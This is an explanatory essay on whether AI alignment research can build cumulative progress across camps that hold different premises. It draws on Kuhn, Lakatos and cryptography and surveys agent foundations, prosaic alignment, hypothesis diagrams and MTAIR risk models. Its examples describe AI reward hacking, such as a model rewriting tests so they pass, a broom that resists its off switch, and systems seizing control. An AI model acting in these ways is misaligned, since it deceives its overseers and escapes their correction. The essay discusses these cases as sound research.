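# Common assumptions and cumulative progress in AI alignment research

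## What cumulative progress and a shared foundation would mean

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Its researchers come from machine learning, mathematics and philosophy, and they disagree about basic matters, such as whether experiments on today's systems reveal anything about the far more capable ones they worry about. As a result, one group often gives little weight to a finding that another considers an advance. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to change this by mapping each other's assumptions, asking authors to write theirs down, bringing opponents together to compare them, and designing problems that people with rival theories can all work on. These attempts all raise the question of whether research can accumulate only if the groups agree on their assumptions, or whether it is enough for each group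 to state them.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to repair faulty software. Nobody has time to inspect every repair, so the company rewards the system whenever a set of automated tests passes. The system can earn the reward by repairing the software, or by rewriting the tests so that they pass whatever the software does. Alignment researchers study this gap between what the company intended and what it rewarded.

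Suppose a team finds a training method that reduces how often a model rewrites its tests from 30 in 100 attempts to 1 in 100. The team sees this as a step in its research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that it expects to help solve alignment, and plans to study larger models and subtler kinds of cheating next. Some mathematicians are unimpressed because they think a much more capable system would cheat only when nobody was checking. They would rather work out what a goal-directed reasoner is before anyone builds a strong one.

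The experimenters and the mathematicians belong to different camps. A camp is a set of researchers who share enough premises to judge one another's work by the same standard, and a premise is a claim that a piece of research relies on but does not establish. These two camps disagree about the transfer premise, the assumption that what researchers learn from today's AI systems holds for much more capable ones. The experiment relies on this premise without testing it. Progress is cumulative when later work, including the work of other camps, can use earlier results. The experimenters will certainly build on their own finding, but it is much less clear whether the mathematicians can use it.

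### A problem, premises and a test of success

Researchers can share just one of three things: a problem, a set of premises, or a test of success. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, collected good examples in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

In the early eighteenth century, a few dozen experimenters across Europe were working on electricity. Most read each other's books, and they shared some version of the premise that nature consists of small particles in motion. Yet Kuhn counted almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction to be fundamental and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated the two as equally fundamental. A third group started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid. The experimenters had no common test of success, and each group gave most weight to the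 phenomena its own theory handled best, so an observation central to one theory was a side effect in another.

A century later, chemists were in nearly the opposite position. John Dalton's atomic theory had given them the laws of constant and multiple proportions and a table of combining weights. They could use these laws to judge which results of each other's analyses were admissible, and they kept doing so while they disputed, sometimes vehemently, whether atoms existed.

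Alignment research looks more like early research on electricity. Its researchers broadly share a problem but lack a test of success. The AI company Anthropic wrote on its alignment science blog in 2025 that the field is unlikely to find a way, at least in time, to tell a successful alignment procedure from one that only appears to succeed, and even less likely to know that it has. This is a forecast, though it comes from people who run such procedures. In the software example, the company can count rewritten tests, but not how often a stronger system would have rewritten them if nobody had been looking.

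### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term from Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, in his original sense, is a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Students learn the field by working through the achievement, then solve further problems modelled on it. Kuhn called this work normal science, and its results accumulate. He compared it to puzzle-solving because researchers can assume that a solution exists and know what would count as one. When important puzzles remain unsolved for long enough, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, a crisis follows, and a new paradigm may replace the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry describes "Kuhn-loss", in which a science can no longer explain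 something after such a revolution that it could explain before.

Kuhn wrote that before a field has its first paradigm, it is divided into schools of thought, and evidence of progress is very hard to find except within them. Each author has to rebuild the field from its foundations and addresses much of the argument to other schools rather than to nature.

The history of electricity is a reason for caution about trying to build a shared foundation by discussing assumptions. Researchers in that field came to share a theory because one school solved a problem so well that the others joined it. Several experimenters who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's account of how the jar worked was the most effective argument for his theory. Within a generation most electricians had adopted the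 theory, although it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Debates about methods and standards were frequent before fields had a shared foundation, but Kuhn judged that they "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement".

He also thought that a paradigm could guide research without an agreed statement of its premises. Scientists can accept that Newton solved a group of problems and still disagree about why his solution holds. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids rather than one. Electricians remained divided, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories and continued their research.

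Some alignment researchers reject the label "pre-paradigmatic". A commenter on *Paradigm-building from first principles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that plenty of authors already choose a paradigm and use it to design an alignment mechanism, and that the label reflects the community more than the problem. Kuhn later wrote, in a 1969 postscript, that early schools have paradigms too. When a field matures, it gains a particular kind of paradigm, one that picks out puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a capable researcher of success. On that reading, a field with several working paradigms can still fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if none of them has yet won over the other camps.

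### A core that nobody gives up

In Kuhn's account, scientists mostly keep their guiding theory when results go against it. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a talk for BBC radio, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) tried to say when that is reasonable. His unit of analysis was the research programme, which has a hard core of claims that its members protect and a surrounding belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when observations conflict with their predictions. For Newtonians, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, they kept the laws and checked their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the deviation.

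Both camps in the software example can do the same. If a stronger system also leaves the tests alone, the mathematicians can answer that it is still too weak to tell when somebody is checking, and the experimenters can answer that the training needed more varied cases if it cheats. Either answer might be right. Lakatos thought a research programme should be judged by whether it predicts facts that nobody expected. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, correctly predicted the return of a comet seventy-two years ahead. In a degenerating programme, people devise theories only to accommodate what is already known. Lakatos set no deadline for this judgment, because he said a young programme may need decades and there is nothing dishonest in trying to revive a degenerating one. That is little help in alignment, where many researchers do not expect to have decades.

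### Sciences of discovery and working artefacts

There is a serious objection to using the history of physics as a model for alignment research. Physicists want to find out how the world works, and they can disagree even about what an explanation would look like. Alignment researchers want to build an advanced AI system that works and is good for people. They mostly agree on this goal but are confused about how to reach it. On this view, large engineering projects such as the Apollo programme are better models, and any eventual theory of AI agents will probably be untidy, as biology is.

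Kuhn's text partly supports the objection. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy confines his pattern to the natural sciences, and Kuhn set medicine, technology and law apart as fields that exist to meet an outside need. He wrote that scientists can choose problems they are likely to solve with the tools available, while engineers often have to take on urgent problems regardless of the tools available.

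But engineers need a way to judge work before the finished thing exists, and Apollo's engineers had one. Everyone on the project accepted Newtonian mechanics, and they could fire a rocket motor on a test stand before anyone rode on it. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether their tests resemble real use. They can agree that AI should do what people intend without knowing whether a drop from thirty rewritten tests to one has brought that any closer. So the objection shows that alignment need not pass through Kuhn's stages in order, but researchers still need a common way of judging results.

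Another objection is that a field should not want a single paradigm. In the discussion of *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, an essay written at the alignment company Conjecture, one criticism was that Kuhn allowed a mature science only one paradigm, when many advances depended on having several. A reader replied that smaller paradigms can coexist inside a dominant one. Kuhn did write that mature communities normally work from one paradigm "or from a closely related set", and that quantum mechanics is a different paradigm for chemists than for solid-state physicists. The reader's defence works for specialities that share basic laws, but not for camps that reject one another's starting points. Lakatos is more useful for understanding those camps, since he treated rivalry between research programmes as ordinary.

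Alignment researchers have worried since at least 2021 that a hasty search for a paradigm would narrow the problem too early. Some now suggest that the field should instead aim to be able to form a paradigm, notice when it fails and replace it. They argue that choosing the paradigm is at least as much of the work as solving puzzles within it, and that a bad choice could waste years the field does not have. Researchers would then need to get better at agreeing on what counts as progress, through reviews, journals and published exchanges. The danger is that they get better at agreeing without becoming more accurate. Where experiments cannot correct a judgement, rankings and votes may measure popularity, and people will learn to tailor their work to them.

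### Results that outlast a disagreement

Mathematicians have long used work whose starting point they doubt by treating it as a conditional result, of the form "if this premise holds, then this follows". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* entry shows how such premises are discovered, using Lakatos's favourite example. In a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and for a time the answer seemed to be 2 for every solid with flat faces. But a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof had relied on a premise that no one had noticed. A mathematician can now write that premise into the theorem, restricting it to solids without holes, and keep the rest.

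The repair's new condition also excludes a frame whose front and back are each one unbroken ring, even though the formula works for it (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). Adding too many such conditions reduces the theorem to the claim that the formula holds for all solids for which it holds. An alignment result that began "if the system never deceives its trainers" would be circular in much the same way.

Cryptography has made more use of conditional results than any other discipline. In 1979 Michael Rabin described a cipher that uses a public number N, the product of two large secret primes. The sender squares the message, divides by N, and transmits the remainder. To read the message, an eavesdropper has to find a number whose square leaves the same remainder. Rabin proved that anyone with a general method for finding such numbers could also find the secret primes.

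The proof works as follows for N = 77. We pick a number, say 2, square it to get 4, and use the eavesdropper's method to find a square root of 4 modulo 77. The four possible answers are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The method has no information about which number we picked, so half the time it returns 9 or 68. If it returns 9, we can find the secret primes. Both 9² and 2² leave the remainder 4 when divided by 77, so 77 divides their difference, which is (9 − 2) × (9 + 2), or 7 × 11. The same steps work when N has hundreds of digits.

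So if factoring large numbers is infeasible, reading the messages is infeasible too. Nobody has proved that factoring is infeasible, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. His result changed how long anyone should rely on the cipher, but Rabin's theorem remained true. Cryptographers who doubt that factoring is infeasible know exactly which results depend on that assumption, and they can prove similar theorems from other hard problems. They can also combine results. If one author derives B from A and another derives C from B, a third can use C without knowing either author, as long as each of them states the dependence on A.

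Naming the premise was only part of what made this possible. Rabin's theorem covers an eavesdropper who only listens. An attacker who can get chosen messages decrypted can use the procedure in the proof to recover the primes. Cryptographers therefore have to specify what the attacker can do as well as what they assume to be hard, and their common definitions of a successful attack let them compare schemes. They disagree about premises but share a test of success, much as the chemists did. They also write the premises in mathematics, so two papers that rely on the hardness of factoring rely on the same assumption. The premise "What we learn from today's models carries over to stronger ones" is much less precise, and two authors who both state it may not mean the same thing.

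Even so, the distinction between agreeing on premises and stating them still applies here. Agreement requires every camp to believe the same thing, but an author can state a premise without anyone else's consent, and a reader who rejects it can still see which parts of the work don't depend on it. Suppose the experimenters write that their method works if the stronger system cannot tell a test from ordinary use. The mathematicians, who doubt that condition, can then study what a system would need in order to tell the difference. But a stated premise may still be false, and a company deciding whether to release a system has to act on a guess about whether it is true. Conditional results can also accumulate without bringing researchers closer to their goal. Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. Carnap had set out to show how evidence partly confirms scientific theories, and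 by Lakatos's account he ended up writing technical papers on drawing coloured balls from an urn.

Opponents who compare their premises often find some common ground, but this is less than a shared foundation. Common ground consists of particular claims that both sides accept, often for different reasons. For example, the experimenters and the mathematicians may both accept that current systems sometimes rewrite their tests, but the experimenters see this as a fault that better training can fix, while the mathematicians see it as an early sign of a failure that training will only hide. A shared foundation consists of premises and standards of success that several camps accept and build on. The mathematicians would then know, before the experimenters published their next result, what would make it a good one.

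## 2014 to 2021: How the camps formed and how their assumptions were first mapped

The experimenters and mathematicians in the software example have real counterparts. Between 2014 and 2018, three approaches to alignment took shape. Each rested on different guesses about how people would build advanced AI, how fast it would improve, and what researchers could learn about it from existing systems. Researchers rarely compared these guesses until 2018, when a few began to do so, first in essays and then in diagrams.

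### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematicians' programme to work out what goal-directed reasoners are. Many of its supporters worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which published a technical agenda in 2014. Their tools were somewhat older. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes a shift in the 2000s from speculation about the future to arguments that use decision theory and Bayesian probability.

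The agenda grew out of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out its steps in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). According to the argument, a superintelligent system will behave as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, because theorems show that any other behaviour is irrational. Nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values. A system that strongly maximises any other function will seize control, since control helps with almost any goal. It will also pass human level so quickly that nobody has time to notice and correct the mistake.

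A familiar example illustrates the theorems. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit she prefers. After three swaps, she has the fruit she started with and three fewer pennies.

In a talk at Google, Nate Soares of MIRI described a broom ordered to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. After a few buckets, it is 99 per cent sure the cauldron is full. Another bucket would make it 99.5 per cent sure, and nothing else affects the score, so it keeps pouring and floods the room. An off switch doesn't solve this. If someone presses the switch too early, the cauldron may stay empty, so a clever enough broom has a reason to keep people from pressing it. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what sort of goal would leave a reasoner willing to let people switch it off.

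They assumed that any technique that worked well enough would produce something close to an ideal reasoner, so a theory of ideal reasoners would apply whichever technique succeeded. They also expected the system to improve quickly, perhaps by redesigning itself, which would leave little room for trial and error. On these premises, researchers could learn little from present systems. Ngo, in his 2026 history *What just happened?*, recalls that Soares described the research in 2015 as a search for what people could not solve even if the problem were far simpler. In 2018 Yudkowsky defended the research with a story about people who want to reach the Moon before anyone has worked out the mechanics of orbits. They study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, and they cannot say which part of the rocket this work will go into.

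### Accidents in machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, then at Google, started from the systems that machine learning researchers were already building. The paper's main example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the model that rewrites its tests in the earlier example does the same thing. The robot cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional answers. It should try out new ways of mopping, but without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

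The paper assumes only that people will keep building AI with machine learning and will give it more freedom to act. None of its five problems depends on how fast AI improves, and researchers can study all five on existing systems. They need the transfer premise only if they want to apply the results to much stronger systems.

This made the work usable by people who thought talk of superintelligence was silly, but it also made it hard to tell from a paper what its authors believed about superintelligence. Most work that might help prevent a catastrophe also helps with smaller problems, and authors tend to justify it by the smaller problems because they are more concrete. Computer scientists didn't customarily discuss in print the harm that a new technique might do. The public knew the idea of dangerous AI mainly from science fiction, which put some academics off writing about it.

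### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano contributed to both earlier approaches. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and wrote several papers on agent foundations. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, he joined OpenAI in 2017 after a doctorate in learning theory and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

Christiano's own approach began with what he called prosaic AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that at least matches people at almost all intellectual work. It is prosaic if building it "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Christiano didn't claim to know that this would happen, but he thought it plausible enough to plan for, and researchers could start at once with techniques they already had. He was answering people who thought nobody could do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like,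 and people who thought aligning a prosaic AGI was probably impossible.

He expected improvement to be quick but not sudden. In a 2018 essay he defined this as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The danger he described was also gradual. In Ngo's account in *Disentangling arguments*, AI systems come to run the most important companies and earn most of the money. Firms and countries that slow down to align their systems lose out to those that do not. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to judge, and nobody can correct the difference between what the systems pursue and what people want.

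Researchers can learn more from present systems under this approach than under either of the others, because it expects the dangerous system to be developed from present ones. Christiano needed a method of supervision that would keep working once the system knew more than its supervisors, so he proposed iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to several copies of an AI assistant. A new assistant learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, which makes it more capable than the old one, and the cycle starts again. The hope is that if imitating a careful person is safe, each round will preserve that safety.

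Yudkowsky objected that the proposal hides the difficult part in how the copies interact. In his history, Ngo also objects that Christiano wrote as if one had to choose between trying to understand intelligence and working on prosaic systems. But people might build an AGI without understanding intelligence and still use an understanding of intelligence to align it. If so, the two camps had less reason than either supposed to treat their agendas as alternatives.

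### Realism about rationality

By 2018 researchers could see that agent foundations appealed to some people and not others, but they did not know why. That September Ngo, one of the sceptics, proposed that the difference came from a view he called "realism about rationality", which holds that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write an exact equation for momentum and prove things about it. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, which biologists cannot describe this way because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

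In Ngo's examples, a realist finds it natural that there should be one ideal theory of how to decide, that AGI will probably be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when they do no visible harm. Ngo had been thinking about these ideas for some time when an argument with a friend prompted him to write the essay. They disagreed about whether a person may accept contradictions in their own moral views. The friend compared this to having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and adopting it as an axiom, and thought that a much more intelligent version of Ngo could not function with such a contradiction. Ngo replied that moral views are more like tastes in food, and that there may be no single correct way to make a person more intelligent.

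Some readers recognised themselves in the essay at once. One called its subject a common crux between himself and MIRI, meaning a question whose answer would change his view of the larger dispute. Another said the essay had changed his mind, and argued that the best way of thinking may not be simple, since better algorithms need not be simpler. His example was multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have since found methods that take roughly n^2.8 and then n^2.4, but each is more complicated than the last.

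Other readers criticized the comparison with biology. Biologists do have a mathematical theory of fitness, and in the simplest case they define fitness as an organism's expected number of descendants. Ngo answered that such a theory yields conclusions like "species evolve faster when there are predators about", and that an equivalent theory of intelligence would do little to help anyone make an AI system safe. One critic replied that the comparison is misleading, because an engineer building something birdlike from scratch, rather than modifying an existing bird, might well need the abstract theory.

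The most damaging reply to the essay came from Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations. He said that realism was not his crux, that giving it up would hardly change his view of MIRI's research, and that the essay attacked a straw man. A sceptic then suggested that someone in Demski's position must believe that we can learn more about ideal reasoners, that this will help us build AI we understand better, and that it will happen in time to matter. Demski agreed with the first claim, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third. His motive was closer to despair about the alternatives. If current ways of building AI are very unlikely to turn out well, a theory that will probably arrive too late may still be the best bet.

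Participants also turned out to have been using the word "realism" differently. One took denying realism to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as real as a theory of liberalism. Another took it to mean that the theory would be about as real as population genetics, which is much more mathematical. A wiki entry on the dispute is titled *Something like realism about rationality* because the participants don't even agree on what the dispute is about.

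In 2020 Ngo pointed readers to a better formulation: how much can we learn about the AI systems we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence? This seems better because it puts the mathematicians and the experimenters in the same position. Both groups study what they can and hope the results carry over, with the experimenters extrapolating up from weak systems and the mathematicians down from perfect ones. Ngo later wrote that he had come to hold a view very close to the realism he had once criticised.

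So he misidentified the hidden premise at first, or at least named one that its supposed holders did not recognise. His attempt was still useful, because they could then say what they did believe.

### Six arguments for one conclusion

A few months after the realism essay, Ngo attended a conference on beneficial AGI and noticed that attendees had quite different reasons for worrying about AGI. He counted at least six arguments in *Disentangling arguments*. He called them distinct because a person could believe any one and reject the rest, though he admitted that they overlap and could be divided differently.

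| Argument | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | A superintelligent system acts like a maximiser and improves too fast for anyone to correct it |
| Target loading | Nobody knows how to make a system pursue a goal, even one they could state exactly |
| Prosaic alignment | AGI may need no new insight into intelligence, and competition punishes anyone who slows down |
| Human safety | No person's values would stay acceptable with absolute power or over immense stretches of time |
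| Misuse and vulnerabilities | AI that does what people intend can still give them terrible weapons, tools of control or fragile infrastructure |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and people can influence how |

A list like this makes it easier to see which arguments a result bears on. The training method that makes a model rewrite its tests less often is relevant to target loading, and perhaps to the prosaic argument, but it does nothing to stop a government from using obedient AI to stay in power forever. Someone who expects slow improvement can drop the argument about maximisers and keep most of the rest.

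Ngo was uneasy about finding so many arguments. If a field's conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. But he also saw an innocent explanation, which is that there can be many different arguments for a justified worry. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a worried person could have pointed to deliberate use, accidental use, political instability, or a runaway chain reaction. The last now seems silly, but the worry was justified. Ngo recommended that researchers state the problem each research agenda addresses and the assumptions it needs to succeed.

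### A diagram of hypotheses

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram with commentary. They tried to show how a belief about one question should affect a belief about another, which a list of arguments does not show.

Some boxes in the diagram contain a disputed hypothesis, phrased as a question. Others contain a scenario, a problem or an approach to research. Arrows lead out of a question for the answers "yes", "no" and sometimes "defer", often with a short reason beside them. An arrow means that an answer lends support to whatever the arrow points to, but doesn't logically imply it. Cottier and Shah warned readers to check whether they agreed with the reason before following an arrow.

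One of the central boxes represents the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with its own goals. People who expect this have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and so to want something close to mathematical proof that a system is aligned before anyone runs it. Those who reject the idea may prefer engineer Eric Drexler's picture, in which people automate the economy with many specialised AI services, none of which pursues broad, long-term goals. Others think the concept of an agent is too confused for the question to have a useful answer until researchers clarify it.

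The camps' founding premises reappear as routes through the boxes. MIRI's route includes agents, sudden growth, the need for deep insights into intelligence, and "inconspicuous failure", the hypothesis that a catastrophic fault will be overwhelmingly hard to recognise in advance. A route close to Christiano's includes the hypothesis that machine learning scales to AGI and "creeping failure", in which small problems pile up because no one ever has an incentive to stop. It also includes a claim about corrigibility, a system's disposition to help its overseers and accept their corrections. A roughly corrigible system may help repair its own remaining faults, so its builders would only have to get corrigibility approximately right. If that holds, and growth is gradual, people can correct course as they go.

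Cottier and Shah left out premises that they considered uncontroversial among safety researchers, so their omissions give a rough picture of the common ground in 2019. The omitted premises included the claims that intelligence can go with almost any goal, that human values are complex, and that a measure of what people want stops being a good one once a powerful system optimises for it. In their commentary, they wrote that a large part of the community still expected a sudden jump in capability, but that the proportion seemed to have fallen considerably over a few years. They attributed much of the decline to writing by Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace.

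Readers pointed out that the diagram had no box for when AGI would arrive, although someone who expects it soon has less reason to start a slow mathematical programme. They also noted that it left out whether AI developers will be careful by default, which matters a great deal to anyone who plans to correct faults along the way. One of the two authors agreed that this second omission was a real crux. When asked about a missing arrow, he said the connection was not strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". He was no longer certain why another arrow had been included, because several months had passed and he had not written down the reason.

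Cottier and Shah designed the diagram to help researchers find where they disagreed, though they thought it could also guide decisions about what to work on. One reader used it to analyse technology companies, then began to rebuild it in software that calculates with probabilities. In October 2021, the same reader asked whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's active plans. By then another team, which included Cottier, was working on a much larger version.

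### Putting numbers on the arrows

In 2021 David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and colleagues began to publish the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which had started with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The team wanted to extend Cottier and Shah's diagram and then turn it into a quantitative model. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), traces a map from analogies with human evolution, through the different technical routes to AGI and the effects of safety research, to the ways people might lose control.

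Nodes and arrows have a stricter meaning in this model. A node is usually a quantity or a claim that can have a probability, though some nodes contain whole maps of their own. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change the probability of B, not necessarily that A causes B. For example, a barometer's reading changes the probability of rain without causing it. The arrows cannot form a loop, because the calculation needs a starting point.

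The software takes experts' estimates for the nodes at the start of the map, each with a range of uncertainty, and picks a random value from each range. It then follows the arrows to the end and records whether a catastrophe occurred. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the share of runs that end in catastrophe is the model's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Users can replace an expert's number with their own and run the model again to see, for example, how much more valuable a particular line of safety research becomes if computer hardware improves faster.

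For example, suppose Ana and Ben agree that a catastrophe requires four conditions: people build AGI this century, it acts as an agent, it has goals that nobody intended, and nobody corrects it in time. Each estimates the probability of every condition, assuming the earlier ones hold. They both give 0.8 to each of the first three, but Ana gives 0.9 to the fourth and Ben gives it 0.1.

Ana's total is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.46. Ben's is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.05. If they compared only their totals, Ana might think Ben doesn't believe in AGI, and they could argue about the wrong question. By comparing the four numbers, they can see that the ninefold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about whether anybody could correct the system in time.

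Equal totals can be just as misleading. Suppose Carla gives 0.1 to the first condition and 0.8 to the others. Her total is the same as Ben's, but she thinks AGI is far off, while he thinks engineers will fix the problem. News of a breakthrough in machine learning should alarm her much more than him.

Some disagreements have no crux, though. If one person gives 0.9 to all four conditions and another gives 0.6, their overall probabilities are about 0.66 and 0.13, a fivefold difference that no single conversation would remove. They may simply differ in how readily they believe arguments of this kind. The MTAIR team partly accounted for this by including people's general prior beliefs about AI in the map.

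The team made more progress on the map than on the probabilities. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post about how to obtain probabilities from experts, mainly asked readers for advice on what would be useful and how to proceed. In an undated comment, apparently about this project, Englander wrote that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative part or reached formal elicitation. The software did run a demonstration, which incorporated a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis on automating this kind of modelling. Carlsmith had spent months breaking the case for catastrophe into conditions much like Ana's and Ben's. In the *Preface*, the student thanks the MTAIR team for showing that formal modelling of such arguments is possible, "even if arduously manual".

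The totals may also not be worth the work. In a more recent discussion of how to estimate the cyber risk from AI models, one commenter guessed that experts would do better if asked directly about the outcome, especially when they know things about a system that the risk model leaves out. That may be right, and it would matter a good deal to a government that wanted a number, but less to Ana and Ben, who wanted to find out what to argue about.

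### One box, two meanings

Ana and Ben could compare their estimates because they understood the fourth condition in the same way. Suppose instead that Ana takes "correct" to mean removing the unwanted goal for good, and puts the probability that nobody manages this at 0.9. Ben takes it to mean noticing that something is wrong and switching the system off, and puts the probability that nobody manages that at 0.1. They could agree about everything that will happen and still give estimates that differ by a factor of nine.

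Cottier and Shah used the most important word in their diagram, "alignment", in two senses. In their commentary, it means either getting a system to reliably do what its overseer intends or getting it to try, depending on the part of the diagram. They acknowledged this openly and could hardly have avoided it, because the camps used the word in both ways. Christiano had argued in 2018 for the narrower sense, in which an aligned system is trying to do what its operator wants but may still misunderstand the operator or make a terrible mistake.

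The two senses of "aligned" can give very different probabilities. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 0.9 chance that a certain system will try to do what its overseer intends, and a 0.6 chance that a system that tries will reliably succeed. Asked for the probability that the system is aligned, one writes 0.9 and the other writes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The map then shows a disagreement where there is none. The map can also hide a real disagreement. If both write 0.54, but one means trying and the other means succeeding, they seem to agree, although the first thinks the chance of reliable success is only about 0.32 (0.54 × 0.6).

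Cottier and Shah split ambiguous boxes in their diagram where they could. Earlier writers had argued about a sudden jump in AI capability without making clear whether it would come before or after human-level AI, so the diagram has a separate box for each. But every split adds boxes and arrows, and some concepts were still too poorly defined to split. Cottier and Shah conceded in their commentary that nobody had formalised "goal-directed" behaviour and that the definition of corrigibility was still vague. These were also among the concepts on which the camps' choice of research most depended. The claim that "corrigibility has a broad basin" lacks the fixed meaning that Rabin's premise about factoring had, and giving it a more precise probability wouldn't change that.

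### An argument against choosing early

Agent foundations researchers would say this is why the concepts have to come first. In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, agreed that the concepts needed work but did not want the field to commit to a single set.

Shimi began by comparing alignment research with complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. A trained reader in complexity theory can tell how a stranger's paper fits into the field, whether it proves that no method can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps or presents a faster method. On an alignment forum, the same reader looks at who wrote the post, scans it for keywords and guesses which school it belongs to. Several people had told him in conversation that alignment research should therefore acquire a paradigm.

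He saw two simple ways to do that and disliked both. The first was for all researchers to study one basic concept, such as agency, in the hope that understanding it would make the solution obvious. But the first paradigm of a science seldom answers the questions that later scientists consider fundamental, and working through successive paradigms takes decades at best. The second was to settle now what kind of AI they were dealing with and what good behaviour meant, and have everyone work on that version of the problem, but then their steady progress might be on the wrong problem.

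Shimi suggested starting from a deliberately vague statement of the task, "make AIs well-behaved". Some research tries to define "AIs" or "well-behaved", and some works out what follows from a particular definition. The rest looks for solutions, which requires assuming some definition of both terms. Shimi allowed for competing definitions and asked authors only to say which they were using. For example, MIRI's work on logical induction defines what it would mean for a reasoner to hold sensible beliefs about mathematical statements it has not yet had time to check, and gives an algorithm that meets the definition. A reader can accept the definition and look for a faster algorithm, or doubt the definition and set the algorithm aside.

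Shimi acknowledged that the scheme did not cover everything. Some of the most basic work, such as research on what makes a good abstraction, had no particular place in it. He planned to test the scheme with two colleagues who were less attached to it than he was. They would use it to review a range of posts, including some he had chosen because they fitted badly.

One commenter doubted that anyone held the view Shimi was arguing against. The commenter wrote that people often complain that the field has no paradigm, but that this is different from wanting to pick one in a hurry. The same person feared that posts would fill up with boilerplate if every author had to explain their framework. Another commenter asked what anyone should do differently. Shimi answered that researchers should stop treating each big agenda as a single unit competing with the others. He said that if they separated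 what each agenda assumes about future AI from what it counts as good behaviour, they could see where the agendas agree.

The commenter who had asked for something practical also noted that Shimi was proposing a single structure for all alignment research, with slots for different paradigms and rules about how they relate. If that structure was more than the loose arrangement the field already had, the commenter argued, it was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, though a flexible and cautious one. Shimi did not dispute this. He replied that an earlier draft had openly argued for giving the field a paradigm, and that he had rewritten it to hint that his proposal was the right way to provide one.

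## 2022: Proposals to state the assumptions and examine them

In 2021, Shimi asked authors to say which definitions they were using. A year later, by then at Conjecture, he turned to premises that researchers might not know they held. He borrowed the term "epistemological vigilance" from French philosophy of science for the habit of bringing the assumptions behind a method into the open and questioning them. For example, a sociologist lacks this vigilance if she asks children to sort their games into three categories that she chose beforehand, then takes the result as evidence that the categories are real.

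Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, listed six assumptions that hold in much of science and engineering but may fail in alignment. He claimed little originality for the items, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and later writers had discussed most of them. Each one fails in some other field, but he collected them because he thought alignment was the only field where all six might fail.

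### Six assumptions of ordinary research

Engineers usually know the limits of what a design must withstand. A bridge has to carry a certain load, and most guarantees in cryptography cover only attackers with limited computing time. Shimi called the assumption that such limits exist boundedness. Nobody has found a comparable limit, other than the laws of physics, on how well a future AI could reason and change the world. A researcher can try to solve the problem without a limit, find a real limit, or impose one. Shimi objected to people who assume a limit to make a proof possible and then trust the limit to hold.

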